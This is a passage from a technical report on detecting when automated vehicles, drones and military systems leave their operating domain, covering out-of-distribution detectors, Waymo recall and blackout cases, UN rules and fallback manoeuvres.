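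The last row shows why developers can't handle two faults by combining the limits for each. Together, the two single-fault rows would allow speeds up to 10 km/h without rain, but a shuttle with neither sensor can't detect pedestrians. The restricted domain for each sensor's failure depends on the other sensor still working. With ten components that can each fail, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations to analyse. A developer could describe only the ten single faults and make the shuttle stop if more than one component fails.

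The restriction also works only if the shuttle detects the fault. A failed radar is obvious, but a dirty lens may halve the camera's range without producing an error message.

Weyns and Andersson describe a similar structure in their wireless sensor network, whose domain is the union of the parts that its three power settings cover. The network needs maximum power to deliver five packets a second when interference is at −28 dB, but only minimum power at −5 dB. If a fault ruled out maximum power, the network could still deliver packets at that rate under light interference but not under heavy interference.

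Later work combines restriction with prediction, so that a vehicle restricts its operation before it reaches a limit. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research by Jiang and colleagues (2024) that connects monitoring to degraded driving, and a demonstration by Aniculăesei and colleagues (2025) of controlled degradation and transfer of control at the limits of automated operation. According to the paper, engineers still make little direct use of fallback policy when they design the vehicle. For the shuttle, a second radar would be worth more at a rainy site, where it must stop if it loses its only radar, than at a dry site, where it would drive 10 km/h slower.

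### Learning the boundary from test runs

Developers can run a system many times in simulation, record where it fails and fit a rule that separates successful runs from failed ones, instead of setting every limit by judgement. The rule might be a small decision tree, such as "outside the domain if visibility is below 180 m, or if the road is wet and the sun is low".

The monitor has to be able to evaluate the rule during operation. A simulator has the exact friction of every metre of road, but the vehicle doesn't, so a rule based on friction may be very accurate in simulation and useless on the street. Developers therefore have to fit the rule to attributes the vehicle can sense, with realistic measurement errors added to the simulated values.

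In an invented example, a shuttle fails in 100 of 1,000 simulated runs, and its developer compares two rules.

| Rule | Runs allowed | Failures among them | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Loose | 870 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Strict | 655 | 5 | 0.8% |

The strict rule cuts the failure rate to about a third of the loose rule's but blocks 200 more runs that would have gone well. Which is better depends on how bad a failure is. The developer should check both rules on new runs, because a rule usually looks better on the runs used to create it. Neither rule provides evidence about conditions the simulator doesn't include.

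*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a training dataset to find the conditions in which an object detector works reliably, and describes this domain in readable rules. The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the fog is dense" can be true to a degree of, say, 0.7. Engineers can cite the rules in a safety case and also run them as a monitor. The researchers compare this monitor with decision trees, which are also readable, and with neural networks, which people can't read.

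*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) also derives operating conditions from data but excludes neural networks that detect unfamiliar inputs, because such a detector would need its own training and safety evidence, and therefore its own operational design domain. The objection is sound, and a weaker form of it applies to every learned rule, since even a decision tree depends on the data it was learned from. But an engineer can read a tree with three thresholds and notice if one of them makes no sense.

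### Waymo's construction zones

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, told the US road safety agency that it recalled 3,871 driving systems in June 2026 after its robotaxis drove into construction zones on freeways (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars identified closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

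The Phoenix cases fit the mismatch in which a system fails to detect a condition. For the Bay Area, Waymo says that some or all of the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause is closer to the mismatch in which a system detects a condition but has no safe response, although the software may have had a safe response available and ranked it too low.

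Waymo had probably considered construction zones, because its software could rank them against other hazards. But the report does not state whether the declared domain included them. If it did, the cars failed inside their domain, and the company needs to improve their driving. If it didn't, the cars left their domain and kept driving, and the company needs a better monitor. The danger to road workers was the same in both cases.

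With the remedy, the software recognises construction zones better, gives them a more appropriate priority and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one, which is a sensible way to handle an uncertain reading. Waymo also changed its operations to identify pre-planned zones better, so that the car does not depend entirely on seeing a sign.

These measures did not end the problem. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways because of a series of incidents in active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then halted freeway service across the United States and filed a second recall over closed lanes, but was still working on a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026)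 puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet.

Suspending freeway service also restricts the domain, but people impose it on every car at once, and it takes effect much faster than a software fix. After an empty Waymo car encountered a flooded road on 20 April, the company made operational changes the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

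The other November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times reports that it came after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The condition "an officer is directing traffic" still held while the officer was out of sight. A monitor for such a condition also needs a rule for when to return to normal operation, such as waiting for evidence that the officer has left.

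### What the UN rules require

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. It adopted the same requirements in two votes because they fall under two agreements with different sets of member countries, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, identifies the two resulting legal instruments as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Under the agreement behind Regulation 185, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks.

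According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must show that it poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also monitor performance after the vehicles enter service, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

In practice, these duties require a system to recognise its limits, because a competent driver notices thick fog or a closed lane. The regulation also contains fallback requirements, which the forum's working party amended in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A vehicle must recognise the edge of its domain before it can start a fallback there. The published accounts give no minimum detection rate or warning time, so a manufacturer may have to justify its own trigger points to the approval authority.

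A guidance document on interpreting the rules was still a draft in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum expected to discuss it in November and vote on it the following March. A UN official quoted by The Korea Herald said the rules were not expected to apply until January 2027. WAM reported in June that they would enter into force in about a month, but the later date comes from a named official.

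The United States voted for the technical regulation but is also working on its own tests. According to Stillman in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and a way to measure each one. A closed freeway lane would be an obvious scenario to test.

### When an enemy supplies the readings

In war, an opponent can block or falsify the information that a monitor depends on. The trigger-point formula is then little help, because jamming can make a perfect satellite navigation signal useless in a second, with no gradual decline to detect. The system therefore has to be ready to lose the signal at any moment. If its response takes 30 s, it must be able to navigate without satellites for at least that long, and the developer should test it under those conditions.

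The main defence against false readings is to compare sources that an opponent can't easily falsify at the same time. Suppose the army's supply truck compares its satellite position with the distance its wheels have covered along a known track. The satellite position is normally off by up to 10 m, and the wheel measurement by up to 1% of the distance. After 10 km, the two should agree to within 110 m, so a difference of 300 m is a clear warning that at least one of them is wrong.

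An opponent who knows about the check can shift the false position slowly enough to stay within the margin. The check therefore limits the error without removing it. If the truck corrects its wheel measurement at a surveyed landmark every 2 km, the margin never grows beyond about 30 m. Two satellite receivers would not provide the same protection, because one false signal could mislead both.

A mission's time limit is easier to protect than its geographical limit. An onboard clock that drifts by two seconds a day gains or loses only about 0.04 s during a half-hour mission, so a drone can ignore satellite time once it has taken off.

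Disagreement between two sources is evidence that something is wrong, but the monitor may not be able to identify which source to reject. It can use the more cautious value or treat the attribute as unknown. It also needs a strict rule for when to accept a rejected source again, since aircraft receivers can take more than half an hour to recover from interference, according to IATA.

Outside reports raise the same problem. A digital signature can show that a message came from a friendly radio, but the enemy may have captured the radio. One cautious rule is to let outside reports narrow the domain but never widen it. A message that a bridge has collapsed would stop the truck, but a message that the bridge is safe would not override a camera that shows a gap. The enemy could exploit this rule by sending false warnings to stop the convoy. The commander therefore needs a way to check warnings,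 such as sending a small drone to look at the bridge, and has to weigh the danger of waiting against that of driving on.

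## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A camera image can satisfy every declared limit and still be unlike anything in a model's training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* demonstrates this with a runway detector and a monitor that compares the aircraft's position and angles with the declared limits. The researchers added blur, fog, noise or excess brightness to 2,212 synthetic landing images but left the recorded positions and angles alone, so the monitor's readings didn't change. The detector made errors on 20% of the original images and on 82% of those with the heaviest noise.

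A developer could add image noise to the list of attributes, but only after thinking of it. The take-off model from Kaakai and colleagues has a similar gap, because its domain omits air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. The model then receives a reading that is within limits but wrong for the situation. The system may still detect the resulting error if the model's output falls outside a permitted range.

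An out-of-distribution detector scores how unlike the training data each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It works without a list of everything that could go wrong.

### How to measure a detector

The detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, summarizes performance across all thresholds in a single number. It equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

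A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many unfamiliar inputs. Suppose its scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves centered on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. Its AUROC is 92%, but at a false alarm rate of 5% it catches only 64% of unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers therefore often also report FPR95, called the "miss rate" below. In most work on whole images, this is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

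### Scores for a single input

A classifier computes a raw score z for each of its K classes and converts these scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple test that treats an input as unfamiliar if the highest probability the model assigns to any class is low. The test needs only the model's output. Its weakness is that the probabilities add up to 1 however strange the input is, so a classifier for cats and dogs must give one of the two at least 50% even when the picture shows an aeroplane. Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that the classifier may give far more if the aeroplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs. The test also makes the opposite error when a familiar photograph contains objects from two known classes,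 because both labels are right and the top probability is therefore low.

The energy score uses the same raw scores but keeps their overall size:

E = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose one image has raw class scores of 9, 4 and 0, and another has 5, 0 and −4. The gaps between the scores are the same, so both images get a top probability of 99.3%. Their energies are about −9 and −5, and the higher energy marks the second image as less familiar. Energy helps detect unfamiliar images that get low scores for every class, but not those that get a high score for the wrong class. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models and found that methods based on class scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

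Other detectors examine the model's internal features, the list of numbers that a network computes just before the class scores. Let e be this list for a new input, μ_c the average list for training examples of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the features usually vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is:

d² = the smallest value over all c of (e − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)

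The matrix scales each difference by how much that feature typically varies. If one feature typically varies by 1 and another, unrelated feature by 10, an input that is 3 away from the average on the first is at distance 3, while an input that is 10 away on the second is at distance 1. The method requires access to the model's internals and enough training examples to estimate the averages and the matrix.

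The distance method fails when the network never learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from its training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and the method reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Irrelevant features also make detection less accurate. Keeping only the most useful features improved the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the researchers had to use the unfamiliar images to identify them.

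An ensemble consists of several networks that a developer trains separately on the same task. They should agree on familiar inputs and may disagree elsewhere. With H as the entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, the disagreement is:

Disagreement = H(average of the networks' probabilities) − average of each network's H

If one network gives a vehicle a 100% probability of being a car and another gives it a 100% probability of being a truck, the averaged probabilities are 50% each, and the disagreement is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. If both networks give each class 50%, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero, because both outputs indicate the same ambiguity in the picture. Five networks need about five times the computing power of one, which matters on a small drone. More training data also reduces disagreement between the networks, even on inputs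 unlike that data. Li and colleagues tested a related measure of a model's uncertainty and found that detection got worse as the amount of familiar data grew.

### Tests on a stream of inputs

A monitor can also compare a whole group of recent inputs with the training data. SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues introduced, does this with established statistical distances. The simplest is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

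D = the largest value over all v of |F_train(v) − F_use(v)|

Here F(v) is the share of values at or below v. If 20% of the training images but 65% of the last 100 frames have a brightness of 80 or less, the distance D is at least 0.45. With a large training set and 100 independent frames, chance alone would produce a D above about 0.14 only 5% of the time, so the light has almost certainly changed.

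SafeML uses the statistical distance between new inputs and the training data to estimate how much accuracy the model may have lost, and it can request human intervention. According to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), its uses include automated driving and drone inspection of wind turbine blades, and a German industry specification on uncertainty in machine learning cites it. The original method did not specify a distance threshold. *Keep your Distance* (2022) proposes a way to set one and uses power analysis to determine how many inputs a test needs. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still lists threshold tuning as a challenge.

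The method suits gradual changes such as dusk or a lens getting dirty. It can't detect a single strange frame, because one frame in a group of 100 moves F_use by at most 0.01.

A conformal martingale tests inputs one at a time, so it doesn't require a group size. For each new input, the monitor calculates p, the share of inputs so far that are at least as strange. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p after each input. When nothing has changed, these multipliers average 1, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. A run of strange inputs makes the stake grow quickly. For example, three inputs in a row with p = 0.01 would each multiply the stake by 5, taking it from 1 to 125.

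This guarantee on false alarms is stronger than most detectors can provide, but it assumes that the order of familiar inputs carries no information. Video breaks that assumption, because a car's camera records several hundred similar frames in succession when the car enters a tunnel. The stake can then grow even if the training data included plenty of tunnels.

### One unfamiliar frame in 1,000

Unfamiliar inputs are usually rare, so most alarms are false even when a detector looks good on paper, as with the Patriot batteries in Iraq. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and that one camera frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar:

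Share of alarms that are true = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 an hour. About 36 of those frames are unlike the training data, and the detector catches 34 of them. It also raises about 1,800 false alarms, or one every two seconds. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be true.

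Combining frames helps a lot if errors are independent from frame to frame. The next table assumes that the monitor divides the video into half-second windows of five frames, and that each unfamiliar object appears in all five frames of a window.

| Rule for an alarm | Unfamiliar objects or frames detected | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single frame | 95% | 1,800 | 2% |
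| At least 3 frames of 5 | 99.9% | 8 | 46% |
| At least 4 frames of 5 | 97.7% | 0.2 | 97% |

This adds a delay of up to half a second, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 12.5 m. An object in view for only two frames can't trigger either of the combined rules by itself.

Consecutive frames are rarely independent, though. A shadow that looks strange in one frame will probably look strange in the next four. If every false alarm lasted for a whole window, 5% of the 7,200 windows in an hour would contain one, and both combined rules would produce 360 false alarms an hour. The real figure for the three-frame rule is between 8 and 360, and only a test on continuous video from the place of use can narrow it down.

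### Benchmark results

The best recent results come from vision-language models, which learn from pictures and their captions. One of these, CLIP, turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, which are close together when a picture and a phrase match. A detector built on CLIP can compare a picture with the names of the known classes and with thousands of unrelated words. If the unrelated words match better, the picture is probably unfamiliar.

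*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that words are imperfect stand-ins for pictures, because CLIP places the two in somewhat different regions. Its detector starts with the class names and 10,000 unrelated words as reference points. It then adjusts them as new pictures arrive, using only pictures that an earlier scoring method classifies with at least 95% confidence. The table gives the paper's comparison on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, averaged over four sets of unfamiliar pictures. The first three rows show earlier methods.

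| Method | AUROC | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability (2016) | 81.6% | 69.6% |
| Energy score (2020) | 91.5% | 39.9% |
| CLIP with unrelated words (2024) | 94.2% | 25.4% |
| Hu and colleagues (2026) | 97.8% | 12.8% |

Results vary widely around the average. The newest method misses 0.5% of the pictures in a set of nature photographs but 28.6% in a set of photographs of places. In a separate test with unfamiliar classes that closely resemble the known ones, it misses 52.9%. The 95% detection rate in the camera example is therefore realistic for obviously strange pictures but much too high for subtle ones.

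Scores also depend on the test sets. *FA* (2025) reports that some of the standard "unfamiliar" sets for ImageNet contain objects from the known classes, so a detector's correct answers can be counted as errors. Simpler CLIP methods do less well. The best one in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) had an average miss rate of 32.9%, though it still did better than models trained on images alone. Using a large vision-language model for the whole task doesn't remove the problem either, since Gemini and GPT-4o both scored lower on unfamiliar images in *OODBench* (2026).

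### Driving, landing and radar images

Driving benchmarks score every pixel because a car's detector must locate the unfamiliar part of an image. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that some of these benchmarks contain animals and unusual vehicles, while others contain small obstacles such as boxes and debris. FPR95 is defined differently here, as the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags when it finds 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

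*Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) ranks detection methods, and the best one wrongly flags 2.1% of ordinary pixels, or 21,000 in a picture with a million of them. The paper's own method, which needs no extra training, flags 61.6%. Many false alarms occur along the outlines of ordinary objects, according to *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), and these are easier to filter out than a solid patch that looks like an obstacle. The ranking uses only 60 pictures, so it provides little evidence about rare objects.

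The runway study shows what a detector adds to other monitors. The detector measures each picture's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejects pictures with extreme values. A third monitor checks the model's internal features for signs of error. All figures in the table are percentages of the 2,212 unaltered test pictures.

| Monitor | Model errors caught | Model errors missed | Correct results rejected |
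|---|---|---|---|
| Declared conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar pictures | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Signs of error inside the model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The three monitors catch mostly different errors, so there is good reason to use them together. But even together they miss more than half of the errors and reject 39% of the pictures the model got right. The paper concludes that this is not good enough for safety-critical use.

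On the altered pictures, the detector caught every error under heavy noise, but only because it rejected every picture. In the thickest fog, it caught nearly all the errors but also rejected pictures the model had handled correctly, and these made up two-thirds of all pictures. Under moderate frosted-glass blur, the model failed on 38.6% of pictures and the detector caught less than a sixth of these failures, presumably because this blur barely changes the four properties.

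For military imagery, the most informative study comes from US Navy and Air Force laboratories. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise ten types of target in simulated radar images with heavy added noise. Their detector used the classifier's internal features to measure how far each new image was from its nearest neighbour among the training images. They set it to flag about 1% of familiar images and tested it on four classifiers.

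| Images | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Simulated, without the added noise | 48% to 92% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16% to 32% |
| Real, from a much higher angle | 82% to 96% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% |

The detector flagged most of the clean simulated images, even though the classifiers remained accurate on them. It flagged a much smaller share of the real images from similar angles, on which the classifiers were less accurate. Accuracy fell at the higher angle, so an alarm would have been useful there, and one might have helped with the missile detector that General Simpson described. But the classifier with the most flagged images at that angle was the most accurate of the four.

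Other radar work uses this kind of detector to find objects. *GEPC* (2026), for example, treats empty sea as familiar and any image containing a ship as unfamiliar, so an alarm is meant to indicate a ship.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Rainey and colleagues' results support an objection that Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) had already raised in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. An operator wants to know whether the model's answer is wrong, and the unfamiliarity of an input is only a rough guide to that. A model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly, in which case an alarm takes a working system out of service. It can also fail on a familiar input without triggering an alarm.

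The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also partly a choice. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test pictures in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nothing in the pictures determines at which step they become unfamiliar.

Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect detector, one that flags every unfamiliar picture and no familiar ones. In most of their 54 scenarios, it missed more than 7% of the model's errors. It would miss a far larger share where unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the model always gets it wrong, while it gets 1% of familiar frames wrong. Out of 100,000 frames, the model makes 100 errors on unfamiliar frames and 999 on familiar ones, so the perfect detector catches only 9% of the errors.

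Their remedy is to judge monitors by how many of the model's wrong answers each one catches. This changed which of the six monitors in their experiments looked best. The advice is sound wherever developers have labelled examples of the model's errors. But no such examples exist for a condition that nobody has recorded, and a high unfamiliarity score may then be the only warning available.

### What a detector can learn

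A detector normally learns from familiar examples alone, which limits what it can achieve. In the earlier example with two bell curves, unfamiliar inputs had scores around 2. A developer who knows this can flag only high scores and catch 64% of the unfamiliar inputs with a 5% false alarm rate. Without that knowledge, the developer has to flag both high and low scores, which catches 52% at the same false alarm rate. If the unfamiliar inputs turned out to be around −2, a detector that flagged only high scores would miss almost all of them. More familiar data wouldn't reveal whether unfamiliar inputs score high or low.

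Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study this limit formally in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. Roughly, a problem is learnable if an algorithm with enough training examples can get as close as desired to the best possible detector. They identify a condition that every learnable problem must meet and prove that learning is impossible in several settings. They add that some of these proofs' assumptions may not hold in practice.

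Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find the earlier results too pessimistic. A strict definition of learnability requires a single number of examples to be enough for every possible situation. If the number may vary between situations, several problems that are impossible to learn under the strict definition become learnable. This only partly supports a safety case, because a developer may not know how many examples their situation requires.

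Training a model on examples of unfamiliar things helps it detect some new inputs but not others. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans into the third group but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another approach trains the model to be uncertain about a large set of outside pictures. When Li and colleagues tested this, it improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy by more than 10% on known objects whose appearance had changed, which is a bad trade-off for a vehicle that has to work in rain.

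Li and colleagues conclude that detectors built on ordinary classifiers are flawed because they measure unusual features or uncertainty about a label, rather than whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The newest CLIP results weaken this criticism for images that are obviously unlike the training data, but it still holds for new classes that look similar to the training classes. Even the best method in Hu and colleagues' comparison misses about half of those inputs.

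### When an opponent chooses the input

An opponent can look for inputs that the monitor classifies as familiar but that still make the model fail. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* lists deliberate attacks among the errors that occur on familiar-looking data. Guérin and colleagues assume that their perfect detector recognises every manipulated picture, but an opponent would try to prevent that recognition.

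A monitor's measured detection rate is more reliable for naturally occurring inputs than for inputs from an enemy, who picks them to exploit the monitor's weaknesses. A developer who cites a 95% detection rate in a safety case should therefore claim it only for naturally occurring inputs and present separate evidence from tests in which people try to defeat the model and the monitor together.

Some hostile inputs evade detection without being manipulated. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag a fishing boat converted for hostile use, because it resembles fishing boats in the training data.

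Detectors that keep learning in service can also be manipulated through the data they receive. Hu and colleagues' method adjusts its reference points to incoming pictures, which is useful when the seasons change. In a contested environment, an enemy may supply some of those pictures and could gradually shift what the detector treats as familiar. Armed forces would be safer freezing the reference points before a mission and updating them only with data that someone has checked.

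The monitor still makes crude interference harder, because a smeared lens or a dazzled camera changes the whole image and is likely to raise an alarm. An enemy therefore has to find a subtler method.

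## What a system does when it leaves its domain

A system that detects it has left its domain needs a fallback. The table lists the main fallbacks in order of how much of the task the system gives up.

| Response | Example | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with tighter limits | The hospital shuttle slows down after a radar fault | Tests at the tighter limits | The new limits don't address the problem |
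| Ask a human | A driver takes the wheel, or a remote worker answers a question | A person with enough time, and often a radio link | The person is asleep, busy or out of contact |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | A backup pulls an aircraft away from the ground | Enough room for the backup to work | The switch comes too late |
| Stop or abort | A car parks, or a drone abandons an attack | A safe place or way to end the task | Stopping creates a new hazard |

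Giving up more of the task does not always make a system safer. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be in greater danger than one that slows down. Designers also combine responses, so that a system prompts a human first and stops only if nobody responds.

### From warning to standstill under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets out such a sequence for automated lane-keeping systems. These systems drive a vehicle on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The driver may do other things but must stay ready to take over, as at SAE Level 3. The original rules limited speed to 60 km/h, but the version in force from January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

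1. The system recognises that it can't continue and issues a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over. For an event it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. For an unexpected problem, such as bad weather or missing lane markings, it must ask on detection.
2. The demand begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Any film playing on the car's own screens stops immediately.
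3. Within 4 s, the warning becomes more intense and includes vibration. The system keeps driving and may slow down, but it should not normally stop yet.
4. If the driver hasn't taken over, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 s after the demand began. It turns on the hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it can start this manoeuvre immediately.
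5. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The car will not move again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system before restarting the engine.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in the 10 s before the manoeuvre. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 9 s and 163 m, so the car stops about 19 s and 524 m after the demand began. From 60 km/h, the same sequence takes about 14 s and 201 m. These figures assume that the car keeps its speed until it brakes and that the manoeuvre starts at the earliest permitted moment.

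The system therefore has to drive acceptably for at least ten seconds after it detects a reason to stop driving, and its trigger points have to be early enough to allow for that time.

A car can travel much farther before stopping if its driver is asleep. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, have shown in the last 30 s that the driver is available. Once the driver counts as unavailable, the system gives a warning and issues a transition demand within 15 s. If the driver fell asleep just after the last confirmation, the car could travel for 55 s before braking. At 130 km/h, it would cover about 2.1 km in total, including the braking distance. The system issues the demand much sooner if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second.

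The car must stop in the available place that reduces the risk most. Systems may drive faster than 60 km/h only if they can change lanes while coming to a stop, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. A slower system without this ability stops in its own lane, where other traffic has to avoid it.

### What counts as a safe stop

The manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition. "Minimal" means that the risk is as low as the situation allows, which may still be dangerous. The new global rules for automated driving use a slightly clearer term, "mitigated risk condition".

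Draft guidance for those rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the end state as a full stop with the parking brake on. Its examples are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. This single label covers states with very different risks, because a car stopped in a motorway lane needs help within minutes, whereas one in a parking spot can wait all night.

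In April 2026, SAE International proposed requiring vehicles to aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules after a domain exit, whether or not a person is there to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). In the same summary, SAE also objected that manufacturers did not have to report a vehicle that had reached its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, and that the text did not define such a place. If this gap remains, regulators could receive records that count a fallback as successful even when the car stopped somewhere unsafe, such as in front of a fire station.

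### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Outages began at about 1:09 pm and peaked roughly two hours later, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Traffic lights went dark, and videos described in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) showed Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on.

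Waymo's cars had a planned response to dark traffic lights. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat such a junction as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and Waymo acknowledges that some of the resulting delays added to the congestion. Waymo reported in a filing to the California regulator that 829 cars had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

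The number of successful crossings is a poor measure of how well the cars performed, because a car that crossed eight signals and then blocked a junction for half an hour would still add eight to the total.

Requesting human help is a cautious choice for one car at a junction where the traffic lights are out, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars send requests at the same time. A backlog can form very quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 remote workers each need 30 s per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, so after 15 minutes 300 cars are waiting and the next car to join will wait seven and a half minutes.

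A mobile network outage may have been another cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which Waymo's public account does not mention. If the cars couldn't reach remote staff at all, hiring more staff would not have helped.

Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law, points out that some stalled cars also blocked each other. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the remote assistance system handles each car separately.

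Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled traffic lights, but Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) report in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* that at least one city official said the cars had impeded emergency vehicles. City officials had also complained about abrupt stops before California approved the commercial service in August 2023 (Fortune, 2025).

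In January 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission asked companies and others how the stoppages had affected police, fire and other emergency services. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, replied on behalf of those services. The question shows that the commission took possible harm seriously, but it does not establish that Waymo delayed a rescue.

Waymo paused its service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service the next afternoon. Parking was a better fallback than waiting at a junction, and would have worked better if the company had started parking the cars earlier.

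Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should reduce the number of requests for assistance, but it also removes a human check when junctions are most confusing. Waymo could also write limits for the whole fleet into its domain, in addition to those for each car. For example, it could stop sending cars into an area when the average wait for assistance exceeds a minute, a condition that no single car can observe.

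### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance keeps a simpler controller ready on board, so the system doesn't have to wait for a human. It has four parts:

- a complex controller, which does the task and may contain a learned model that nobody can fully verify
- a monitor, which checks whether the system is getting too close to a limit
- a switch, which transfers control
- a backup controller, which has one narrow job, such as braking, and is simple enough to verify

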